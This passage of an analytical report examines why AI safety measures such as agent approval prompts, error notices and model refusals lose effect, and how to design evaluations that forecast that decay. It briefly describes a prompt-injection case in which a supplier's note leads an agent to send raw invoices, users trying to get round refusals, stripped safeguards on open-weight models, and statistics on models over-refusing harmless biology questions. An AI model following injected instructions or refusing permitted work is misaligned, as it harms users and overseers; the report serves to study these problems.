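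Selection is a more serious concern, because Anthropic doesn't report choosing the position of the dangerous command at random. People who click quickly may get through more prompts. Suppose careful testers block 20 percent of dangerous commands and hurried ones 5 percent, at any point in the session. If four fifths of the early group are careful but only hurried testers reach 50 prompts, the block rate will be 17 percent in the early group and 5 percent at 50 prompts, even if no one's attention changes. Assigning the position at random would rule this out if the researchers also counted the testers who stopped before reaching it.

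Even if the decline is real, it explains little of the overall failure. If every tester had kept up the early rate, 83 percent would still have approved the dangerous command. Some may have brought habits from earlier work with coding agents, or not understood the command. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything of their own. People may well be more careful with their own files, although knowing they were being evaluated may also have made these testers more careful.

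Anthropic published the result when it was about to replace most approval prompts with the automated check, so a poor human score supported its decision. Its earlier article was more cautious and described the check as "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. The 13.6 percent figure is best read as a measure of how people perform when they click through prompts during a task, and they may be able to do far better if they try.

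### Tests with more bad requests

Two smaller studies without Anthropic's commercial interest also planted bad requests, and people did much better in both. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

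| Study | People | Bad requests per person | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 in a whole session | 14 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45 |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60 |

*Share of planted bad requests that people blocked, in percent.*

Someone who meets a bad request every two or three prompts has good reason to keep reading them. Tests like these probably overstate how well people would catch bad requests in ordinary work, where they are rare. But the three studies also differ in their participants and tasks, so the table doesn't prove that rarity caused the difference. A better test would vary the share of bad requests within one task.

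The studies also differ in which actions they count as bad. In Yan's study, 88 percent of participants who saw every prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 21 percent let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Nobody had asked for either action, but many travellers would welcome the call. A planted item gives a clear result only when nearly everyone would agree on the right answer, as with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

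### What the prompt shows

Some approval prompts fail even the first time a person sees them because they leave out the information needed to judge the request. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful reader who sees only this request has no reason to deny it.

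The four groups in the study saw different amounts of information:

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55 | 92 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43 | 90 | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33 | 88 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24 | 86 | 33 seconds |

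*Approvals in percent, with 20 people in each group.*

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, which only reorganised it, may have made no difference, since the bounds on its effect run from a 20-point fall in unsafe approvals to a 4-point rise. The fullest prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the plain one. At 100 prompts a day, an extra 17 seconds each would add nearly half an hour. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, so it is unclear whether people would still read the longer prompt at the end of a week.

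Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of single actions. Users may well read plans more closely because plans come up less often and more depends on them. Plans also give users more information, which may help explain the difference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which people without technical training usually can't judge.

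But the 39 percent figure has the same weakness as the 97 percent approval rate, because nobody knows how many of the plans should have been rejected. People can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work another way. To find out whether they examine plans more closely, researchers would need to plant a dangerous step in one.

### Months of use

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Some answer hundreds of prompts in a day, so they can answer fifty in less than a morning. The best available evidence on longer exposure comes from a related task, reviewing finished code.

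Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people for up to seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4 percent in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

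The agents' code may instead have improved, since all four main agents received updates during that time. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because comments declined most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. But I would expect the same pattern with better code, because a reviewer who reads closely and finds nothing wrong also has less to comment on.

Experience also predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. Submitting the same faulty code to new and experienced reviewers on the same date would show the effect of experience more clearly.

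*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software workers, of whom 33.6 percent said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. However, 76.6 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. That care helps only if the person notices that a request is unusual, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was meant to be obvious.

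Reviewing an agent's code carefully, or knowing the risks, doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70 percent compared with 43 percent), and differences in how much they used agents did not explain the gap.

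### Switching prompts off

People can also stop answering prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic's August article. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic analysis, new users automatically approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with experience of about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent.

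If prompts are off in a quarter of sessions and people block 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in the rest, they block about 10 percent overall. Switching prompts off may reduce blocking by less than this suggests, because the people who do it may be the ones who would have approved everything anyway.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105 of these reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear (some reports involved both). These counts don't include the total number of sessions, so they can't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts.

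Software could instead handle routine requests and ask people only about the rest, much as hospitals can remove irrelevant alerts. Yan's study included a small test of this, in which an AI model allowed 8 harmless actions by itself and asked one group of participants about the other 10, including all 7 bad ones. These participants blocked 53.9 percent of the bad actions, slightly less than the 59.6 percent among people who saw all 18 prompts. The difference could easily be due to chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to wear anyone down, but the result doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts lead to better decisions.

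### Notices that AI can make mistakes

Chatbots often display a fixed notice that their answers may be wrong. The notice works when a user rejects or checks a wrong answer, just as an approval prompt works when a user blocks a dangerous command.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Half the conditions included a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed 15.9 percent of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

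The title is more definite than the result. The odds ratio's bounds, 0.46 to 2.59, correspond to a rate of roughly 8 to 32 percent with the warning, so the warning could have halved or doubled the students' reliance on the advice. The students also followed little of the advice, which left little reliance to reduce. Because the cases were ambiguous, the trial can't show whether the warning made anyone more accurate.

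Many of the students had probably already seen this notice in ChatGPT. If so, the students who weren't shown it in the trial already knew what it said, and those who were shown it may have stopped noticing it long before the trial. The trial would then have measured the effect of showing a familiar notice once more, which is the relevant question for a product that everyone already uses.

Other studies give little reason to expect a large effect. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot replies about health problems. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Hedged wording made little difference, and people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its advice. Between 11 and 36 percent of participants judged each wrong reply accurate. The replies differed in several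 ways at once, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that a disclaimer even increases trust, because some people take it as a sign of honesty.

Training can also fail, even when it prepares users much more thoroughly than a notice does. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberately inserted serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions.

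### Warnings that depend on the answer

A notice on every answer doesn't help the user identify which answers are wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 20. If the user chooses those 20 at random, they will include 2 of the wrong answers on average.

Now suppose that a warning appears on only 20 answers, including 7 of the 10 wrong ones:

| Answers | Number | Wrong | Chance of an error |
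|---|---|---|---|
| All, with a fixed notice | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| With a selective warning | 20 | 7 | 35 |
| Without a selective warning | 80 | 3 | 4 |

*A hypothetical assistant, with the chance of an error in percent.*

A user who checks the 20 marked answers finds 7 errors instead of 2 for the same effort. However, the 3 unmarked errors become more convincing, much as AI labels can make unlabelled images more believable. The added trust is mostly justified here, because only 4 percent of the unmarked answers are wrong.

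Warnings help only if they appear on the answers users need to check. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies to compare the models' answers. DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer in only some of its answers, but there was almost no correlation between how often a case drew disclaimers and how often it drew potentially harmful answers. Such disclaimers don't help a user decide what to check, even though they vary from answer to answer. The wording of an answer can also mislead users. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the language models of the time systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which led people to rely on wrong answers.

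A selective warning can also lose value when the assistant improves. Suppose only 10 answers in 1,000 are now wrong, and the warning still marks 70 percent of wrong answers and the same share of correct ones (13 in 90). It then appears on 7 wrong answers and about 143 correct ones. The chance that a marked answer is wrong has fallen from 35 percent to under 5 percent, and users could reasonably stop checking. The remedy is to require stronger evidence of an error before showing the warning as errors become rarer.

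Researchers also need to measure how a warning affects people's acceptance of correct answers. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and a notice makes people reject an extra tenth of both wrong and correct answers, they reject 1 more wrong answer and 9 more correct ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by giving each participant a mix of correct and incorrect answers across eight questions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also records whether people follow links or search the internet before they decide, which is closer to the behavior a warning is meant to prompt.

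### Warnings over days and weeks

There is less evidence on repeated use of chatbots than of coding agents. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked to an AI model on five days. With repeated exposure, they rated AI models more highly as advisers and became more willing to accept and act on their suggestions. If trust grows like this in ordinary use, people will rely more on a chatbot over time even if they read its error notice as closely as on the first day. It would then look as if the notice had lost its effect. Only a comparison with equally experienced users who never had the notice could show whether it had.

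Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested selective warnings for two weeks with 45 frequent chatbot users. A browser tool passed each answer to a second AI model, which marked problems such as overconfidence, flattery or possibly invented facts. Nearly all participants reported greater awareness of potential harms, but their behaviour did not necessarily change in any discernible way. The study was designed to measure awareness, behaviour and opinions of the tool, not whether the response faded as the warnings became familiar.

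Researchers have found that people respond less to approval prompts as a session goes on, though selection may account for some of the decline. The other signs of habituation are still predictions based on older experiments with computer warnings. If habituation is the cause, people should catch more planted commands on Monday morning, after a weekend's rest, than on Friday afternoon. If they have instead learned that the prompts are nearly always harmless, the rest should make little difference.

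Even the decline in the effect of error notices is an inference. The same is true of the periodic reminders that some laws require companion chatbots to show, telling users that they are talking to a machine. These reminders resemble fixed notices because they appear whether or not the user has forgotten this. Habituation should therefore weaken them most in the heaviest users, who see them most often and are probably the people lawmakers most want to reach.

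## Refusals by AI models

When an AI model refuses a request, it withholds its help whether or not the user pays attention, whereas a user can read a warning and go ahead anyway. Refusal is therefore an automatic measure, and habituation should do little to weaken it.

Users can respond to a refusal by asking again or taking the request to another model, much as drivers can drive differently once they have antilock brakes. The effect of refusals also depends on what people ask for, which may differ from what the developers tested. Selection and ecological effects should therefore matter more for refusals than habituation does.

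### Test prompts and real requests

Developers usually measure refusals on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. Such a rate ignores how common each kind of request is. They propose a correction:

**failures in use = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests**

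They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using request shares from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

| Type of request | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1 | 0.14 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6 | 0.79 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8 | 5.93 | 901 |

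*Refusal rates and shares in percent. The last column applies the formula afresh, because the published results for the last two rows don't follow from it.*

The model did slightly better on sexual content than on violence in the benchmark, but in use it would fail about six times as often on sexual content. Both inputs are uncertain. *WildChat* (2024) reports that two automated classifiers flagged 8.1 and 6.1 percent of user messages as toxic, but both flagged only 3.7 percent. The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, which is doubtful because two well-known benchmarks overuse openly incriminating phrases that, according to *Intent Laundering* (2026), even minimally skilled bad actors rarely use.

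In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI compared its own test prompts with real ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21 percent of difficult test prompts about harassment, while 63 of every 100,000 replies in real traffic contained disallowed harassment. The rates differ because most real messages have nothing to do with harassment, and because OpenAI chose test prompts that earlier models had failed on.

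When a new version replaced an old one, the tests correctly predicted whether the failure rate in use would rise or fall in 16 of 27 comparisons, but in only 7 of the 13 where that rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, unsafe answers about sexual content fell from 6.6 to 3.9 percent on the tests but rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies in use. No version gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the tests did not show that unsafe answers about extremism rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies in use between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

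Failure rates also varied while a single version was in use, often by more than they changed between versions. The cause is unclear, because users may have asked for different things from week to week, and OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during that time.

The mix of requests differs between companies too. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 3 to 4 percent of Perplexity conversations were toxic, compared with 11 to 13 percent of Grok conversations. A refusal policy tested on one service's users could easily perform differently on another's, although toxic language is not the same as a harmful request.

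### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones:

999 / (999 + 95) = 91 percent of refusals are mistakes

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, only about 1 percent of the same model's refusals would be mistakes. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, therefore also estimates how often the service's flags would be right if only 1, 5 or 10 percent of the text were harmful.

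The rate of mistaken refusals can change after launch. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes automated monitors set to flag 1 percent of harmless messages in one public chat log. With the same settings, they flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of harmless messages in another log. At 3.6 percent, 97 percent of the refusals in the example would be mistakes.

Users could reasonably learn to treat refusals as errors, just as doctors learn to dismiss alerts that are usually irrelevant. But the 91 percent is an average, and the share of refusals that are mistaken ranges from all of them for someone who asks only harmless questions to none for someone who asks only harmful ones. Users also can't override a refusal the way doctors can override an alert, so distrust weakens refusals mainly by leading people to ask again or switch to another service, or by putting pressure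 on the company to refuse less.

Current models rarely refuse ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent of medical questions in nine languages and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent overall but 2 percent in Zulu. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of mistaken refusal of any recent model.

In some technical fields the rates are far higher. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research, including 12 harmless ones that were each tried five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92 percent of the harmless prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42 percent. With so few prompts, these figures are weak evidence about biology as a whole. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites an independent tester who reported that the later Claude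 Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

Much of this caution is deliberate. Anthropic says that the safety classifiers on Fable 5.1, which screen requests separately from the model, will keep blocking some harmless uses because of the model's greater cyber capabilities. They block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch. It is hard to block malicious requests without also blocking harmless ones. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity-related coding requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

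A low average rate of mistaken refusals can hide a group of users who meet them every day. A biologist may learn within a week that refusals are usually errors, while most other people seldom see one. A pilot that recruits typical users will miss this group almost entirely.

### What users do after a refusal

Comparing conversations with and without a refusal is misleading because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue, whatever the model replies. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing what users do after the same model refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one. Models' replies vary randomly, so the difference in what users do next is mostly due to the refusal. For Koala, an early open model, this adjustment reduced the apparent effect of a refusal from 21 percentage points to 3.

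The study covers 15 models in two public chat logs. It gives 13 reasonably precise estimates, each for one model in one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six show no clear effect.

Among users who wrote again, 58 percent repeated or rephrased the request, 10 percent changed the subject and 8 percent complained. Another 20 percent deliberately tried to get round the refusal, about three times the share who did so after receiving an answer. Users who continue the conversation have therefore usually not accepted the refusal.

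The logs can't show how many of the users who left had given up and how many went to another service. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the users were mostly enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products.

A refusal by GPT-4 lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 17.4 percentage points with the March 2023 version, 13.4 with the November 2023 version and 9.8 with the January 2024 version. This decline may reflect habituation, with users becoming less put off by refusals as they got used to them. But the wording of the refusals and the mix of users also changed, and the margins of error overlap widely. Even if habituation was the cause, it would not have changed what the refusals withheld.

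Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested repeated refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed each of 599 participants 18 replies from an AI system. Depending on the group, none, two or four of these were refusals, with or without a short reason.

| Type of refusal | Two refusals in 18 replies | Four refusals in 18 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reason | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| With a reason | 1.91 | 1.41 |

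*Average satisfaction with a refusal, from 1 (not at all satisfied) to 5 (completely satisfied).*

People disliked bare refusals equally at both rates, whereas giving a reason clearly helped only when refusals were rare. Unlike the rest of a refusal, the reason works only if the user reads it, so this result fits the idea that repetition weakens measures that depend on attention. Four refusals may instead have made the system seem incompetent, whatever reason it gave. The system refused because information was missing or conflicting, and people may react differently to refusals on safety grounds.

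Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. A company that trains its models on user ratings could therefore weaken their refusals without intending to.

### From flat refusals to partial answers

A model can also give the harmless part of an answer and leave out the rest. For example, it might explain in general terms how a type of fraud works without giving steps to follow. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate different responses to the same requests. Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction more than twice as much as a partial answer did. The nine models they tested seldom gave partial answers.

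Companies have since moved in this direction. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge whether its output is safe instead of whether the user's intent is bad. Training penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards helpful ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier model, on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and its remaining failures were less severe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider research trend towards explanations and safer alternatives.

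When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95 percent of sessions involve no such switch.

Partial answers should reduce the harm done by mistaken refusals, because a user with a harmless purpose gets something useful and has less reason to leave. It is less clear that they stop people with harmful aims from trying another model. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants playing a malicious role reacted worse to a justified refusal than those in a harmless role did to a mistaken one. But they were acting, and the study did not measure whether anyone would have switched models.

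Partial answers also make refusal rates harder to compare over time. Kireyev had two automated judges label the same replies. In ordinary traffic with GPT-4o-mini, the second judge labeled as answers 82 percent of the replies that the first had labeled as refusals, probably because many of those replies offered some help. A fall in a company's refusal rate may therefore mean that its models have become less strict, or only that they now refuse part of a request instead of all of it.

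### Help from other providers

Suppose that a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests, but 60 percent of the people it refuses get the same help elsewhere. The net reduction is:

0.95 × (1 − 0.60) = 38 percent

In the accounting formula, the coverage factor is 0.4. The company would still record a 95 percent refusal rate, and it could not detect the loss through a trial within its product, because the help comes from somewhere else. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term *marginal risk* for the risk that an openly released model adds to that of existing alternatives. The benefit of a refusal is also marginal, because it depends on what help is available elsewhere.

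A user whose request is refused by one AI model can often turn to another. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97 percent of the biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, while models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused 1 percent or less. The gap depends on how the researchers framed the prompts. Under another framing, those three models refused between 31 and 87 percent.

Help from elsewhere may also be less useful than the model's. If it is half as useful, the reduction in the example rises to 0.95 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.5) = 66.5 percent.

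Refusals become more effective as more providers adopt them, because people who are refused have fewer alternatives. A hypothetical market has five equally popular providers. Those that adopt refusals turn down 95 percent of harmful requests, and the others turn down none. After a refusal, 40 percent of people give up. The rest either try one other provider at random or keep going until they have tried all five.

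| Providers that refuse | If people try one other provider | If people try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 39 | 23 |
| 4 | 63 | 30 |
| 5 | 92 | 84 |

*Share of harmful requests that never get an answer from any provider, in percent.*

The first provider to adopt refusals adds 8 points, while the fifth adds 29 if people try only one alternative and 54 if they try them all. The last provider to adopt refusals contributes the most, like the last drivers to put on seat belts. A pilot at one company would therefore understate what the same policy could do if every provider adopted it. The bottom row is probably too optimistic because it assumes that each provider's failures are independent, and similar models may well fail on the same requests.

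Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make full coverage hard to reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that their safeguards are much easier to remove than those of closed models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already modified thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards. For a determined user, such a model works like a provider that never refuses, so the effect stays close to the one in the fourth row of the table.

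However, open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the gap at less than a year and shrinking. A few companies may be the only providers of help that requires the newest models, and if all of them refuse, the effect could be close to that in the fifth row. That effect would shrink as open-weight models catch up, even if the companies' refusals worked as well as before.

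### Missing data on harm

Refusals are meant to prevent harm, but refusal rates measure only how often a model refuses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it causes. For most kinds of misuse, nobody has measured how much harm refusals prevent.

Nonconsensual sexual images are a partial exception, because making the image is already a harm and some of the requests are public. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 50,041 public conversations on X in which Grok generated images. In 1,526 (3 percent), someone asked for such an image and Grok complied. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person shown and may have consented. The true number could be higher, because the researchers checked by hand only the conversations that an automated detector had flagged.

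A large share of these cases came from people who made repeated requests. Refusing them might have prevented many images, or sent the most persistent users to another tool. The study covers only activity on X, so it can't distinguish between these outcomes.

A randomised trial could measure the difference, but as Kireyev notes, the company would have to answer risky requests on purpose. Following refused users to other services is also difficult, particularly if they run an open-weight model on their own computers. The 60 percent in the example is therefore only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If 20 percent of refused users got the same help elsewhere, refusals would prevent 76 percent of the harmful help, but if 90 percent did, refusals would prevent less than 10 percent.

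## Designing evaluations that forecast the loss of effect

Most pilots compare a group that has a safety measure with one that doesn't. That comparison can show that the effect shrank during the pilot, but not why. To forecast what happens next, an evaluation needs groups that differ in the suspected cause, such as how long people have had the measure, whether they volunteered, or how many of their neighbours have it.

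### New and experienced users on the same day

Suppose that a warning prevents dangerous mistakes by 20 more users in every 100 in its first week, by 14 in week 4 and by 11 in week 8. Habituation could cause this decline, but so could fading novelty or competition from a growing number of other signals. Two more random groups, starting in weeks 4 and 8, help to narrow it down:

| Group starts in | Effect in week 8 if people habituate | Effect in week 8 if novelty fades or other signals multiply |
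|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Week 4 | 14 | 11 |
| Week 8 | 20 | 11 |

*Invented effects in percentage points.*

Real results will often fall between the two columns. If the newest group showed an effect of 16 points, habituation would account for 5 of the 9 points lost and the other causes for 4. The test can understate habituation, because newcomers may have seen the warning on a colleague's screen or become used to similar warnings elsewhere.

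Google's studies of ads blindness use the same kind of comparison. A single long trial was not enough because seasons and updates to the ad system could change the results by more than users' slow learning did, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model. Their first solution was to add a *post-period*. After one group had seen a changed version of the ads for months, both groups saw the same version, so any remaining difference in clicks came from what people had seen before.

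A post-period gives no result until the trial is over, so Google added the daily groups of newcomers described earlier. A typical study still took about three months. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) traces users' learning to the quality of the ads they had seen, and uses quality measures from short trials to predict that learning. Google then halved the number of ads in its mobile search results.

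In a post-period for a warning, both groups should get the warning, because habituation to it shows only when it is on the screen.

More starting dates give a more detailed picture, but each group is smaller. Sadeghi and colleagues compare Google's staggered design with a cheaper method that uses only two groups and tracks how the gap between them changes. With *k* equal groups, and a correlation of *ρ* between a user's behaviour at two dates, the variance of the estimated learning is larger in the staggered design by a factor of:

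**2*k* / [8(1 − *ρ*)]**

If *ρ* is 0.5, the factor is 7 with 14 groups but only 1.5 with three. The cheaper method can't distinguish learning from anything else that changes the effect over time, such as a holiday season. Using three groups, with one starting late, is often a good compromise.

### Stopping the measure

Another way to study past exposure is to take the measure away from a random part of the group. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, did this with Opower's home energy letters to customers of a utility on the American west coast. Of the trial's 78,887 households, 34,942 began receiving letters in October 2008. After two years, the letters stopped for about 11,600 of these, chosen at random.

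Households that received a letter every three months cut their electricity use by about 0.25 kilowatt-hours a day around each of the first four letters. The saving then shrank at a rate that would have eliminated it in about four months had the next letter not arrived first. From the fifth letter onwards, the immediate response was only about a quarter as large.

Anyone who measured only the reaction to each letter would have concluded that the letters were wearing out. In fact, total savings were still growing:

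| Letters after the second year | Savings in year 2 | Savings in years 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Stopped | 0.66 | 0.61 |

*Kilowatt-hours saved per household per day. The figure for year 2 is an average over both groups.*

After households stopped receiving the letters, their daily savings shrank by about 0.12 kilowatt-hours each year, and about two thirds of the savings remained after two years. Savings decayed six to twelve times more slowly than they had between the first letters. Households had apparently formed habits or made small changes at home that no longer depended on a reminder.

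This persistence affects whether the programme is worth buying. Over the four years, two years of letters cost 2.15 cents per kilowatt-hour saved. A planner who assumed that savings would end with the letters would have expected 4.42 cents, more than the 1.6 to 3.3 cents that one estimate gives for other energy-saving programmes.

Withdrawing a computer warning from some users for a month would show whether they stay careful without it. If they do, the company can show it less often. When the warning returns, comparing their responses with those of users who kept seeing it tests for habituation. A third group could get a new design on the same day. If the new design increases responses but the break does not, fading novelty is the more likely explanation, although a month may also be too short for people to recover from habituation.

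All of these designs depend on proper random assignment. When the utility added 44,000 households in 2011, it assigned them by whether their street numbers were odd or even. The households due to get letters were already using 0.69 kilowatt-hours a day less than the others, a gap as large as the effect of the letters in their second year. Comparing the groups before the intervention starts reveals such problems.

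### Fitting a decay curve

Once a trial has measured the effect at several dates, a curve can extend it into the future. A simple curve that falls towards a floor is:

**E(t) = F + (E₀ − F) × exp(−t / T)**

E₀ is the effect at launch, F is the floor it declines toward, and T is the time it takes for about 63 percent of the eventual loss to occur.

In the example above, the effect falls by 6 points in the first four weeks and by 3 in the next four. If the loss keeps halving every four weeks, the later losses (1.5, 0.75, ...) add up to another 3 points, so the floor is 8 points. T is 4 / ln 2, or about 5.8 weeks. A straight line through the first two points would instead reach zero in about week 13. The first forecast supports launching the warning, but a team relying on the straight line would expect it to be useless soon.

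Unfortunately, a floor fitted to three points is very uncertain. Small changes in the last measurement move it a long way:

| Effect measured in week 8 | Fitted floor |
|---|---|
| 9 | −16 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 11 | 8 |
| 12 | 11 |

*Percentage points, with effects of 20 in week 0 and 14 in week 4.*

If each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the estimated floor has a standard error of roughly 5.7 points, and its 95 percent bounds run from about −3 to 19. A measurement with the same 1-point standard error in week 26, when the fitted curve is almost at its floor, would have bounds of about 6 to 10. To get that precision from the first three dates, the trial would need more than 30 times as many people.

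Better statistics help only a little. In a simulation by Sadeghi and colleagues, the effect decayed at a true rate of 0.33 a day for 14 days. The two-group method gave an estimate of 0.34, with a standard error of 0.05. The staggered design, with its 14 small groups, gave an estimate of 0.58, with a standard error of 2.1, which is too large for the estimate to be useful in forecasting.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, fit the same kind of curve but combine every comparison between groups that started at different dates. In their simulations, compared with Google's method, this halved the width of the confidence intervals around the learning curve. The average error in the estimated long-term effect fell only from 0.15 to 0.13, presumably because the data still ended before the curve reached its floor.

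A decay curve also assumes that the surroundings stay the same, which they did not for the depression alert at UCLA Health.

### Keeping a holdout

A holdout is a small random group that goes without a safety measure after launch, so that evaluators can still estimate the measure's effect months or years later. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes how platforms such as Facebook keep holdouts to measure the combined effect of many changes, and uses one for a nine-year experiment on advertising. A holdout meant to evaluate a single warning should get every other change to the product, or the comparison will mix the effects of those changes with the warning's.

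Few companies run tests for that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools what 26 experts, mostly from 15 online platforms, knew about predicting long-term effects. Typical tests last three days to three months. The experts agreed that novelty effects are common but that effects rarely change from helpful to harmful. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

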